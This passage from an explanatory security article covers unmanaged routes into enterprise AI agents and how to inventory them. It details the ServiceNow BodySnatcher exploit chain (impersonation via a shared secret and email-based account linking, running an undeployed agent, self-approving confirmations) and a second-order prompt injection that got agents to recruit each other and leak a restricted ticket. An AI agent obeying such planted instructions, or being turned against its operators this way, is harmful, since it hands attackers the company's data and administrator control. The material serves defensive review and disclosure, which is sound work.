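# Unmanaged execution paths for AI agents: calls outside approved channels and test agents left in production

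## What makes an execution path unmanaged

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools connected to other systems. Microsoft divides an agent into a model that makes the decisions, a memory, tools that might search a database or send email, and an orchestration layer that repeatedly feeds information to the model and acts on its output until the task is over. Companies build agents on platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI Agent Studio. An employee can build one quickly in Copilot Studio, with little or no programming.

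An organisation usually approves an agent for particular channels, which are the places where it deliberately offers the agent to users, such as a website chat, Slack or Microsoft Teams. A channel is one kind of execution path, meaning any route by which a request can make the agent run. An agent often has others, including some that the platform creates by default and some left over from building and testing. An execution path is unmanaged when it works but the organisation has not reviewed and approved it.

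### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company's agent answers questions about leave and books days off in the HR system. A program, rather than a person at a chat window, sends it the message "Book Friday off for Dana Reyes."

Salesforce's *Get Started with the Agent API* describes how such a call reaches an agent on its platform. An administrator must first activate the agent and register the calling program as an app, which gives the program a key and a secret. The program sends both to Salesforce's login service and receives an access token, a string that it attaches to every later request. It then sends the agent's ID to the API's web address (the endpoint). The platform opens a session and returns a session ID, which the program uses to send messages and receive replies without a chat window.

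Checking the token authenticates the caller, but a valid token does not show that the caller is authorised to run this particular agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes a platform that separates authentication from authorisation. Each agent has access rules that allow it to be invoked by users with specified roles (the default), any logged-in user, or everybody, including guests who have not logged in. The platform checks the invoking user against those rules before it applies the identity under which the agent will run, which determines what data the agent can reach.

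The orchestration layer passes the model the message, the agent's instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a structured call, in this case "create a leave record" with a name and a date, which the surrounding software executes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as only proposing an action, which the system must still authorize or reject. The HR system receives the call, checks its credential, and either writes the record or rejects the call. The result goes back to the model, which calls another tool or writes a reply.

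| Step | What decides | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The calling program | Which agent to contact, and with what request |
| Authentication | The platform's login service | Whether the credential is genuine, and whose it is |
| Permission to invoke | The agent's access rules | Whether this caller may run this agent |
| Set-up of the run | The agent's settings, or on some platforms the request itself | Which version runs, and with whose permissions |
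| Planning | The language model | Which tool to use, and with what details |
| Tool call | The connected system | Whether the credential permits the action |
| Reply | The language model | Whether the task is finished, and what to answer |

The HR system, near the end of this chain, typically receives a credential and a command but not the conversation. If the credential permits bookings for any employee, the system will accept a booking that the original caller had no right to make. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

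### Published, active and reachable are separate facts

On several platforms, an agent can run even if nobody has published it. Three separate facts are involved: whether the agent is published on a channel, whether it is active (meaning that the platform will run it when called), and whether it can be reached through an API.

The clearest case is Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. Microsoft says an agent's endpoint is "live the moment you create the agent, with no separate publish step". By default the endpoint also serves the newest version, and any edit, even to a single prompt, creates a new version. Saving an experiment therefore puts it into service, including in Teams if the agent is published there, unless someone has pinned traffic to an older version. By default, callers must sign in through Microsoft's identity service and hold a suitable role on the project, and the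 endpoint does not accept API keys. This limits access to colleagues on the project, who may still be a larger group than anyone reviewed.

The word "publish" adds to the confusion. In Foundry it now refers only to distribution through Teams and Microsoft 365, as Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* explains. Publishing used to create a separate resource with its own endpoint and identity. Those older resources still serve traffic, so a team that rebuilds an agent under the new arrangement can have both versions answering requests until someone deletes the old one. In Copilot Studio, a maker must publish an agent at least once before adding any channel. Microsoft supplies a demo website where colleagues can try the agent, but the site is not meant for production use. A custom application can also connect to a Copilot Studio agent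 through the Direct Line API, which Microsoft's *Publish agents to channels and clients* lists among the advanced options.

Other vendors make activity a separate setting. Notion gives each agent a status of "active" or "disabled", where active means that the agent can run. Salesforce, in its *Agent API Developer Guide*, promotes "headless" agents, which have no user interface and which other agents can invoke. These agents are designed to be active and reachable without appearing in a chat window. So removing an agent from Teams may not stop it from running, and researchers have run an active ServiceNow agent without using any channel.

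### The unmanaged set

The definition of an unmanaged path can be put as a subtraction. Let W be the set of routes that work and A the set of routes that the organisation has approved. The unmanaged set is then

U = W − A,

that is, every route in W that is not also in A.

The company reviewed the HR agent for one channel, a chat in Teams. When the maker created the agent, the platform gave it an API endpoint. During a trial, the maker set up a webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request, so that an online form could trigger bookings. A draft version that the maker used for testing still answers anyone who has the test link. W is {Teams chat, API, webhook, draft} and A is {Teams chat}, so U is {API, webhook, draft}.

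The size of U is a poor measure of danger. The draft may be open to three colleagues, while the webhook in this example is open to anyone who learns its address. An approved route can also be badly protected. Membership in U means that nobody has checked the route. A route leaves U when someone closes it or reviews and approves it. Removing the Teams chat takes one route out of both W and A, but it leaves U unchanged because the other three routes are still open and unreviewed.

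Whether a route counts as unmanaged depends largely on how specifically its approval is written. If the record specifies "Teams, version 3, running with the employee's own permissions", then version 4 in Teams is a new route and belongs to U, the unmanaged routes, until someone reviews it. If the record says only "Teams", the old approval covers version 4 even though nobody has reviewed it. An organisation can read A, the approved routes, from its own files, but W, the routes that actually exist, is harder to establish because the organisation has to discover them.

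### Whose permissions, and which credentials

When the agent calls a tool it has to use somebody's permissions, and there are three candidates.

An agent can run with the permissions of the person who calls it. For example, an HR agent that acts as the employee chatting with it can see only what that employee can see. ServiceNow calls this "dynamic user" and makes it the default. Microsoft describes the same pattern for assistants that work on behalf of a signed-in person.

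An agent can use its maker's credentials. The person who built it logs in to the connected system once, and the agent uses that login for everyone. In a February 2026 post on common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, Microsoft warns that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions. Makers tend to choose this setting for convenience during testing, and it stays in place after publication. Copilot Studio normally defaults to the end user's credentials and warns a maker who changes this, but according to the same post, some tools default to the maker's login. Workato's *Agent Studio security* also describes agents whose actions depend on either the builder's connection or the end user's identity.

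An agent can instead have its own identity. In ServiceNow, this is an "AI user", a dedicated account whose roles stay the same whoever invokes the agent. One reason ServiceNow gives for using it is that an agent may need privileges its caller lacks. A separate identity makes the logs easier to read because they show that an agent acted and not a person, but it does not by itself limit what a caller can obtain through the agent.

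The same agent can act under different identities on different routes. In Salesforce's API, a setting in the request that opens the session determines whether the agent runs as its assigned user account or as the account behind the token. A webhook call often has no signed-in person behind it, so the agent can't use the caller's permissions and needs another identity. Suppose a manager who can open every salary record built the HR agent. The HR system refuses an employee who asks the agent in Teams for a colleague's salary, but the agent gives the salary if the same question comes through the webhook, which runs on the manager's login.

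Programs prove these identities to one another with credentials. The simplest is a static secret, a fixed string such as a password, which works until someone changes it. An API key is a static secret that identifies a program or account to an API. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of such a key is enough, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. An OAuth token lets one application act in another without the user's password. It has scopes, which limit what the application may do, and it can be set to expire. But scopes are coarse. Permission to send email, for example, does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. Tokens can also depend on static secrets. In the Salesforce example, the program exchanges a static secret for a token, so anyone who steals the secret can obtain new tokens for as long as the secret remains valid.

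*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that put the share of organisations running agents on shared API keys at 45.6%, and the share treating agents as identities in their own right at only 21.9%. When agents share a key, the receiving system's log may not show which of them acted, and revoking the key cuts off all of them.

### Running the agent and using its credentials

The HR agent has credentials on both sides of it. A caller presents one to reach the agent, and the agent presents another to the HR system. Someone who steals the caller's credential can make the agent run, which is an execution path. Someone who steals the agent's credential can go straight to the HR system while the agent sits idle. That is an access path without execution. (An access path is any route to data or systems through credentials issued for an agent, whether or not the agent runs.)

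If an intruder steals an agent's key or token and uses it directly, the safeguards built into the agent don't help. The agent's instructions do not apply, the model has no opportunity to refuse, and the platform records no conversation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes this risk for keys and tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. An intruder who holds one can carry out sensitive operations under a trusted name and bypass the agent's behavioural guardrails.

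The remedies are also separate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that terminating a task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already underway. Disabling the HR agent would close all four of its execution paths, but a copied token could still work.

### Four kinds of neglected agent

Unmanaged paths accumulate around several kinds of agent that nobody is looking after. A test agent is an agent, draft version or test account made for development and not approved for production use. A dormant agent is an active agent that has not run for a stated period. The period matters because an agent for annual reviews is idle for most of the year. Microsoft's ready-made search for dormant agents uses 30 days. An ownerless agent has no current person accountable for it, often because its maker has left.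 A never-registered agent is missing from the organisation's records. Surapani and colleagues call this a "shadow agent" and note that its actions may appear to other systems under only a generic key, which makes them impossible to trace to anyone.

These labels describe an agent's purpose, recent use, owner and registration, so one agent can have all of them. Suppose the HR agent's maker copied it in March to test a new form, never entered the copy in the company's register, and resigned in June. By September the copy has not run for 90 days. It is now an unregistered test agent with no owner, and it is dormant by a 90-day threshold. If it is still enabled, it will answer the next request that reaches it.

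An agent can be risky even when it is new and in use. Microsoft's post describes a new help desk agent that a member of the support team connected to an internal database. They let callers use it without logging in because they assumed only colleagues would do so. Microsoft counts more than half of the post's ten risks in this simple agent. The example is an illustration, not a documented incident, but Microsoft says that similar agents are common in real environments and that security teams rarely receive a signal when someone creates one.

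### How an agent differs from a forgotten service account

For decades, IT departments have dealt with old service accounts, which are logins for programs instead of people, whose passwords still work. A neglected agent could be just another case of the same problem.

An agent lets a caller who has stolen no credentials do more than a conventional service account would. A conventional service account, as Surapani and colleagues put it, runs a stable program against predefined resources, so a caller who triggers the program gets only what its developers wrote. A caller can give an agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out with its own permissions. The difference may not matter for someone who has stolen a service account's password, since they can already do whatever the account permits.

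In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to patch all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The insider needs no password or knowledge of the logging system. A conventional patching program would have no function for deleting the logs.

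An agent's permissions and tools still limit what a caller can get out of it, so a neglected agent that can only read a public holiday calendar poses little threat. But Surapani and colleagues observe that giving an agent a new tool expands the actions it can take without any new code being deployed. If the company gives the HR agent a payroll tool in June for employees in Teams, anyone who still has the webhook address from the trial may be able to use that tool too.

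## How an active agent was run without a channel: the ServiceNow case

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, who led research on cloud software at the security company AppOmni, ran an AI agent inside ServiceNow without logging in or using any channel. The only thing he needed to find out about the target company was an administrator's email address. The agent created an account for him and gave it administrator rights.

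AppOmni named the vulnerability BodySnatcher, and its official number is CVE-2025-12420. Costello reported it on 23 October, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts (an instance is one customer's copy of the platform) and emailed customers about the flaw. The public entry in the CVE list, a catalogue of software flaws maintained by MITRE (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

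Customers who run ServiceNow on their own servers had to install the update themselves. These are the versions AppOmni lists:

| Application | Affected versions | Fixed from |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's own entry in the CVE list starts the affected range for the agents application slightly later, at 5.0.26.

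ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026. But an attack would have been hard to spot because ServiceNow processed the impersonated conversation under the real administrator's account.

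Most of the technical detail comes from AppOmni, which launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents on 19 November, about three weeks after the fix (AppOmni, 2025). This commercial interest is a reason to discount its description of BodySnatcher as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. But ServiceNow's entry confirms that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do.

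### How outside messages reach ServiceNow

Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's older chatbot. It identifies a user's request and then runs a topic, a fixed workflow for a task such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Through it, users can do only what a developer has written into the topics.

Companies connect Virtual Agent to Slack or Teams through the Virtual Agent API, which uses one web address for all such integrations. Each integration has a configuration record, called a provider, that determines how ServiceNow checks and translates incoming messages.

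A provider has to identify the integration that sent the message, and it can do so with a static secret that the integration includes each time. It also has to identify the ServiceNow account of the person typing. ServiceNow does this through account linking, which matches a person on an outside service to a ServiceNow account so that their requests run as that account.

When ServiceNow added AI agents to the platform, it also added providers that let outside agents communicate with them. Costello's attack started with these providers.

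### The four weaknesses

Every customer's instance came with the same static secret for the new providers. Anyone who learned the secret could send messages to any other instance where the providers were active. This gave them little by itself, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an anonymous outsider.

The new providers also linked accounts by email address alone. A sender who had the secret and supplied an administrator's address could act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

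Matching by email is an ordinary feature of the platform. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* describes it for Slack, Teams and Workplace, where it saves employees from linking their accounts by hand. Its sample script appears to take the address from a reply sent by the messaging service, which has already signed the person in. In Costello's attack, the sender supplied the address, and nothing verified that it was theirs.

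Even so, Costello thought impersonation alone posed a fairly small risk. He could message a human support worker under an administrator's name, for example to request an account for a contractor. But ServiceNow sent the replies to a preset web address, so he could not see them.

The attack became serious when Costello found a way to start agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, introduced by Google, that lets agents from different vendors call one another. ServiceNow had built an API for it that required a ServiceNow account. Costello studied the API's code and found that it rewrote each request into the format of the Virtual Agent API and placed it in the same queue, addressed to an internal topic called AIA-Agent Invoker AutoChat.

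This topic starts agents by opening a plan for the run and calling an orchestration topic, which has a planner split the goal into subtasks and then runs the agent on them. ServiceNow built this topic for agent-to-agent traffic, but it also accepted requests sent directly through the Virtual Agent API, which did not require callers to have an account.

ServiceNow prevents customers from opening this topic in its design tool and hides some of the code involved, so parts of Costello's description are his best reconstruction. For the same reason, a customer's own reviewer could not have found this route by looking through the usual screens.

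A stranger who reached the topic still could not run most agents, because the platform checked the caller against each agent's access rules.

The last piece of the attack was the Record Management AI agent, one of several example agents that ServiceNow supplied with the application. It had a tool that could create a record in any table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. Every customer received the same example, with the same identifier on every instance, so an attacker did not have to look it up. ServiceNow agents normally work with the permissions of whoever calls them, so an ordinary employee could not have used this one to become an administrator, but Costello called it using an existing administrator's identity.

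| Weakness | What it gave an attacker by itself | What the attacker still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| One secret for all customers | A way to send messages as an anonymous outsider | Anyone's permissions |
| Account linking by email address | Nothing without the secret; with it, messages in another person's name | A way to make the platform carry out an open-ended request |
| Internal topic that accepted Virtual Agent API requests | A way to ask for an agent | Permission to run the agent |
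| Powerful example agent | Only what the caller could already do | An administrator's permissions |

Costello combined them by asking the agent, in an administrator's name, to create an account and give it the administrator role. He could not see the agent's replies, so he would not have had the new account's identifier to include in a second request. He therefore put both tasks in one request, so that the agent could use the identifier from the first task in the second. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

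The agent's flexibility makes the attack hard to block at a later stage. Costello points out that if a company requires employees to log in through a central single sign-on service, an attacker could also tell the agent to allow direct logins, and so still use the new account.

### An active agent needs no channel

ServiceNow customers had generally understood that, after testing, an agent could run only if someone had deployed it to a channel with Now Assist (ServiceNow's generative AI features) switched on. Costello found that the topic instead required the agent to be active and the calling user to have permission to run it.

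ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* describes a setup page where the administrator chooses which chat assistants may call the agent and then separately switches the agent to active. An administrator who chooses no assistants but leaves the agent active might reasonably but wrongly assume that nobody can reach it. ServiceNow advises administrators to activate an agent only when they want users to be able to use it. The advice is sound, but it does not mention that an active agent can also be used without the assistants listed on that page.

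In the terms of the HR example, the approved set A was empty for an example agent that the customer had never deployed, but the working set W contained at least one route. An administrator checking the list of channels would have seen no sign of that route.

The platform checked the administrator's permissions, which were in order, and ran the agent. This check was only as reliable as the account linking that came before it.

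The same two conditions apply to a company's own staff. By Costello's account, an employee with the right role and access to the A2A API could have run an undeployed agent without impersonating anyone. That may be harmless if the agent is meant for that employee, but it is less so if the company kept the agent off every channel because it was unfinished.

### Why human confirmation did not stop the attack

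The example agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode, which means the agent must ask for approval before using it. The agent reported that it was ready to create the account and waited for an answer.

ServiceNow sent that question to the fixed web address, so Costello never received it. He waited a few seconds, until the agent had probably reached that stage, and sent a second message as the same administrator telling it to proceed. The agent created the account and asked again before assigning the role, and Costello again told it to proceed.

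The agent asked the person who had made the request to approve the proposed action. This helps when the agent is at fault, for example when the model misunderstands an instruction, because the user can see the action and refuse it. ServiceNow describes supervised mode as protection against an agent that does not work as expected. It does not protect against a dishonest caller, who will approve their own request.

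An approval step can catch an impostor only if the impostor cannot answer it. The platform could send the approval request to a different person, or to the real account holder through a separate route such as an authenticator app. ServiceNow does something similar when an automated workflow runs an agent in supervised mode. *Use an AI agent action*, from ServiceNow's documentation, explains that the workflow's designer names a "support user" to review the agent's work. That person does not have to be the one whose action started the workflow.

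### Was it only an authentication bug?

There is a good case that BodySnatcher has little to do with how companies manage their agents. A stranger impersonated an administrator, and anyone who can do that can cause damage on any platform. ServiceNow's public description of the flaw mentions impersonation but not agents. Costello writes that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attack at the account-linking stage.

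In August 2026, ServiceNow patched three more flaws, all with the maximum severity score, that could let attackers run code or reach data without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026). Retiring old agents does not remove the need to patch flaws like these.

The objection is right about how the attacker got in, but it doesn't account for how much the agent let him do afterwards. Impersonation alone let Costello send one-way messages to a help desk, but with the agent he could take over the instance. ServiceNow's CVE entry classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", and the company removed the agent as part of its response.

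The attack would have failed against every agent on the platform if the providers had required a second factor. A customer who deactivated the example agent would have stopped only this version of the attack, because the attacker could have looked for another active agent. That would have taken more work, since the agents a company builds for itself do not have identifiers that an outsider can copy from another instance. Better authentication was therefore the more valuable fix, though having fewer active agents would have limited what an impostor could do.

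The example agent came with the software. Nobody at the customer had built it and then forgotten it or left it behind when changing jobs, as typically happens with neglected agents. Even a company that approved every agent its employees made would have missed this one unless it also reviewed the agents its vendor installed.

### What the patch removed and what customers still control

ServiceNow first responded by replacing the providers' secret and removing the Record Management AI agent, which stopped the attack as Costello had demonstrated it. He does not say whether each customer now has a different secret. He also reports no change to the rule that an active agent can run without a channel if the caller has permission, so customers should assume it still holds.

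Other parts of the problem are in the customer's own settings and code. If a company wrote its own provider for an in-house chatbot, and that provider uses a static secret and matches users by email address, it has the same weakness as the ones ServiceNow repaired. Updating the platform will not necessarily fix it. Employees can also build agents as powerful as the example that ServiceNow removed. Costello recommends reviewing every agent before it goes into production and regularly removing unused ones. ServiceNow has an approval setting for the reviews and lists agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

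His main recommendation is to require multi-factor authentication for account linking, because someone could steal even a strong secret from the company or a supplier. He prefers authenticator apps to text messages, which criminals can intercept by taking over a phone number.

An administrator can easily make this change without it taking effect. The provider's account-linking field has options that include a second factor, but a separate script does the linking, and users have to supply the second factor only if that script issues the challenge and checks the answer. In ServiceNow's instructions for text-message chats through Twilio, choosing "Verification question and MFA" also fills in a linking script. A company that has written its own script should try to link an account without the second factor and confirm that the attempt fails.

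Multi-factor authentication works for a person in Slack, who can open an app and read a code, but a program that calls an agent overnight cannot do that and needs its own credential.

### How a ServiceNow agent can be called today

ServiceNow's current documentation describes several ways to run an agent apart from chat:

| Route | What starts the agent | What someone must set up |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | A user's message | The assistants allowed to call the agent |
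| Trigger | A specified event | A trigger on the agent |
| Automated workflow | A step in the workflow | An "AI agent" step, which requires a workflow designer or administrator role |
| Script | Code running on the platform | A script that starts a workflow |
| A2A | An outside agent or program | Settings for outside access, a credential and suitable roles |

ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent* advises makers that an agent meant only for chat does not need a trigger. A reviewer can therefore treat a trigger on a supposedly chat-only agent as a sign that someone has extended its use.

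A workflow's designer can choose autonomous mode, in which the agent runs without anyone's input or approval. The workflow can use the agent's output in later steps, such as sending an email. A reviewer who has read only the agent's settings will not see how the workflow uses that output.

Scripts are a less direct way to run an agent. When a user asked how to start an agent from code (karthiknarl, in *Trigger AI agents from a script*), the ServiceNow employee Warren Chan replied that a script cannot start a single agent but can start an "agentic workflow", which coordinates agents. Another participant added that a script can also start an automated workflow that contains an agent. In Chan's example, the script's author fills in a field naming the user for the conversation. It would be worth testing whether the platform then applies that user's permissions or the author's.

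ServiceNow now advertises the A2A route as a feature with several controls. In its September 2026 instructions, ServiceNow tells administrators to turn on third-party access for the instance and authenticate callers with OAuth or an API key. In an April 2026 guide, ServiceNow employee Yogesh Shinde also describes a switch on each agent, an account for the calling program and roles for that account. Callers can target any active agent that has a tool, including agents that ServiceNow supplies.

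Shinde's troubleshooting list helps a reviewer interpret the response to a request for an agent's "agent card", the description that outside callers fetch first. If the agent is inactive, the request can return a "not found" error. If the agent is active but its switch for third-party access is off, the card lists no capabilities. An agent with an empty card may still run, so a reviewer should try to call the agent as well as fetch its card.

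Shinde's guide also dates ServiceNow's built-in A2A support to version 6.0 of the agents application, but Costello found the A2A code, and the topic behind it, in version 5. If Shinde's date is right, some customers had a working route into their agents before ServiceNow formally offered A2A support, and a list of advertised features would not have revealed that route.

Unlike in October 2025, an outside program now has a documented way to reach an agent and must present a credential that the customer issued. But a company that removes an agent from every assistant and leaves it active has closed only one of the paths listed in the table.

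### When one agent recruits another

Costello had already found another way around the limits of a channel, in which the attacker gets one agent to call another without having to impersonate anyone.

When a ServiceNow agent cannot finish a task alone, an orchestrator can search for another suitable agent to help. It can find one only if the underlying language model supports the feature, both agents belong to the same team, and the second agent is "discoverable". According to AppOmni, all three conditions were met by default. Agents deployed to the same chat assistant joined the same team automatically, often without anyone realising it.

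In his experiment, Costello deployed two agents that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other was the Record Management AI agent, the same example he later used in BodySnatcher. He then created a low-privileged user who could submit tickets but not read other people's.

That user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. The instructions were to copy the contents of another, restricted ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if the agent could not do so itself. When the administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, it read the instructions and recruited the records agent, which copied the contents. The low-privileged user then opened their own ticket and found the restricted information in it.

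Security researchers call this second-order prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in data that an agent later reads on someone else's behalf. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to send records out by email and to give a user the administrator role.

The recruited agent was on a channel in this experiment, so it was not hidden as an undeployed agent is, but the attacker had no access to that channel. Their request went from a text field in a ticket to an agent that could only read and summarise, and then to one that could change records. A reviewer who approved each agent separately would not have considered this combination.

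The number of combinations grows quickly. In a team of n agents that can all find one another, each agent can recruit n − 1 others, which gives

n × (n − 1)

possible direct recruitments. A team of ten has 90. Splitting it into two teams of five reduces the number to 40, and a sensible split also keeps the agents that read text from strangers away from the agents that can change records. AppOmni recommends separating teams by task for this reason.

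Human confirmation works better here than it did in BodySnatcher. AppOmni found that these attacks succeeded only when the agents' tools ran autonomously. In supervised mode, the agent would have asked the real administrator to confirm the action. The administrator had asked for a ticket to be sorted, and would have had reason to question a request to copy a different one. AppOmni also warns about a system setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously if any one of them does.

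ServiceNow confirmed that it intended agents to be able to recruit one another, and it updated its documentation without changing the feature. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this recruitment was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Recruitment is therefore a more lasting concern than the shared secret. ServiceNow has since removed the records agent, but a company that builds a similar one and accepts the defaults will recreate the route.

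### Questions for a reviewer of any platform

Answering most of these questions requires a test, because neither the settings screens nor the list of channels would have shown the route Costello used.

- If we remove an agent from every channel, what can still run it? Try this with a harmless agent, calling it through each API and from a workflow.
- Which agents came with the software, and which of them are active? Somebody in the company should be accountable for each one that stays on.
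- Did the vendor give other customers the same secret? A company with separate test and production instances can begin by checking whether both arrived with the same one.
- When an outside service tells the platform who a user is, who supplied that information? An address from a service that has signed the user in is better evidence than an address that the caller typed.
- Do several APIs lead to the same internal function? If so, does each of them check the caller, or does the function rely on a check that only one of them makes?
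- Who receives a request for confirmation, and could the person who gave the original instruction also approve it?
- Which other agents can this agent call, and can any of them do something that its own users may not?

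## Build an inventory of agents and the routes to them

Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* lists four questions a security leader should be able to answer: how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to, and what data they can access. A ServiceNow customer could have answered all four in October 2025 and still missed the route Costello used, because none of them covers who can make an agent run.

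The simplest way to record that is in two linked lists, one with a row for each agent and the other with a row for each route. The HR agent from the earlier example has one row in the first list and four in the second (Teams, API, webhook and draft). A single list with one row per agent doesn't work well because the callers, version and permissions can differ between routes, as they do between the HR agent's Teams chat and its webhook.

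### What to record

| Field | List | Entry for the HR agent and its webhook |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Agent | A named person in HR, with a deputy |
| Purpose | Agent | Answers questions about leave and books days off |
| Environment | Agent | Production |
| State | Agent | Active |
| Tools | Agent | Search the leave policy; create a leave record |
| Stored credentials | Agent | A manager's login to the HR system: where the platform keeps it and when it expires, but not the secret |
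| Endpoint or trigger | Route | Webhook address, called by an online form |
| Version | Route | 3 |
| Accepted callers | Route | Anyone who has the address |
| Identity used | Route | The manager's login |
| Last run | Route | 14 March, from a log that goes back 90 days |
| Approval date | Route | None |

The entry for accepted callers should come from a test where possible, since the agent's maker may only know who was supposed to call it. The last-run entry should include the period the log covers, because "no runs" means little if the log covers only a week.

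Blank cells can be hard to interpret later, so it helps to write "none", "unknown" or "not applicable" instead. In Microsoft's list of fields for Copilot Studio agents, an empty publication date means that the agent is still a draft. But an empty agent identity could mean either that the agent predates Microsoft's current identity system or that its maker used Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot whose agents have none of the list's identity fields.

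The AgentsInfo table in Microsoft Defender is close to a complete record. It has columns for each agent's owners, version, tools, permissions, channels, triggers and endpoints, including whether each endpoint is open to outside connections. It has no column for the agent's last run or the date the company approved it, so someone has to add those from the logs and approval files.

The inventory would also help an intruder, because it lists the ways into each agent and the credentials the agent holds. Few people need to see all of it.

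### Discovery sources and their blind spots

No single source contains every agent, and some sources find only agents that have recently done something.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform exports | Agents on one platform, sometimes including drafts | Other platforms, and often the routes to each agent |
| Identity-provider records | Agents that have their own identity | Agents that use a person's login or a shared key |
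| OAuth grants | Outside applications with access to company data | Static keys, and whether an application contains an agent |
| API gateway logs | Calls that pass through the company's own gateway | Calls that go directly to the platform |
| Invocation logs | Agents that ran, and often who called them | Idle agents, old runs and runs that the platform does not log |
| Network traffic | Company devices that contact agents or model providers | Agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud |
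| Billing | Agents or projects that use paid capacity | Idle agents and agents covered by a flat fee |
| Source code | Scripts that call agents, and keys left in files | Agents built without code, and whether a script is in use |
| Device scans | Agents on employees' computers | Agents in the cloud |

A platform export is usually the best place to start because it can include agents that have never run. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* describes an export that covers all agents made in Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, including drafts, and shows new or deleted agents within 15 minutes. The export leaves out agents supplied by Microsoft or other software companies, agents built in Foundry or SharePoint, and older "classic" chatbots, which have their own page. It is also unavailable in Microsoft's US government clouds.

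The Microsoft 365 admin center has a different list, which includes many of these missing agents but no drafts. The two totals will therefore differ even when both are correct, and a company needs both lists.

For each Copilot Studio agent, the Power Platform export gives the owner, environment, channels, login requirement and sharing settings. It also shows whether the maker or the user supplies the login for each connector (a ready-made link to another system), so a reviewer can find agents that run on the maker's login without opening them one by one. But the export describes the published version, so a tool added to a draft does not appear until someone publishes it. If an agent has more than 200 connectors, the export contains a random 200 of them.

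The export's channel field can leave out routes to an agent, though it is easily mistaken for a complete list. The export has no field for API endpoints. Automated workflows, which Microsoft calls flows, have separate records with their own triggers. If an online form starts the HR agent through a flow, the trigger is in the flow's record, and a reviewer who exports only the agents will miss it.

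Identity providers, the services that manage a company's logins, can reveal agents on several platforms at once, but searching them for agents is awkward. Microsoft says some queries in its identity system cannot return only agents, so an administrator has to fetch all the results and filter them.

Logs can miss security-relevant activity. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft creates the usual interaction record only for signed-in users, not for anonymous conversations. The agents open to the most people can therefore be the hardest to see in that log. Datadog also found that Copilot Studio had failed to log some administrative changes, including the removal of an agent's login requirement. Microsoft fixed this in October 2025, but Datadog later found that two of the four affected events were logged inconsistently. Microsoft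 could not reproduce the problem.

Billing data can help identify agents that are in use, but not agents that nobody has called. Microsoft (2025) lets administrators manage message capacity for each Copilot Studio agent, so an unfamiliar agent using that capacity is worth investigating.

Device scans find agents that never appear in a cloud platform's export, such as coding assistants on employees' laptops. Microsoft's version records whether such an agent approves its own actions and which tool servers it connects to. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that a Fortune 500 company found 18,000 agents on its devices after approving only 300. The figure comes from a keynote in which the security company CrowdStrike introduced the product that counted them. The article names coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and if each installation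 counts as an agent, one popular tool could account for thousands. The 300 approved agents may be of a different kind. An inventory therefore needs a written definition of an agent before anyone compares its totals.

Some agent registries list only the agents that someone has entered. AWS (2026) offers a catalogue in which teams can register their agents by hand, and promotes it as giving "complete visibility". Such a catalogue is a good place to keep the approved list, but it will miss any agent whose maker didn't register it unless it also receives data from another source.

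### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations as a set of searches

Microsoft's February 2026 post on Copilot Studio, the source of the earlier help desk example, also helps with filling in the record. It lists ten common misconfigurations and gives one or more ready-made searches for each, 17 in all, which an analyst can run in Defender. Several concern tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other systems.

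| Misconfiguration | What the searches find | Field it helps to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sharing | Agents open to the whole organisation or to other organisations | Accepted callers |
| No authentication | Agents that anyone with the link can use | Accepted callers |
| Risky web requests | Requests that bypass a ready-made connector, lack encryption or use unusual ports | Tools |
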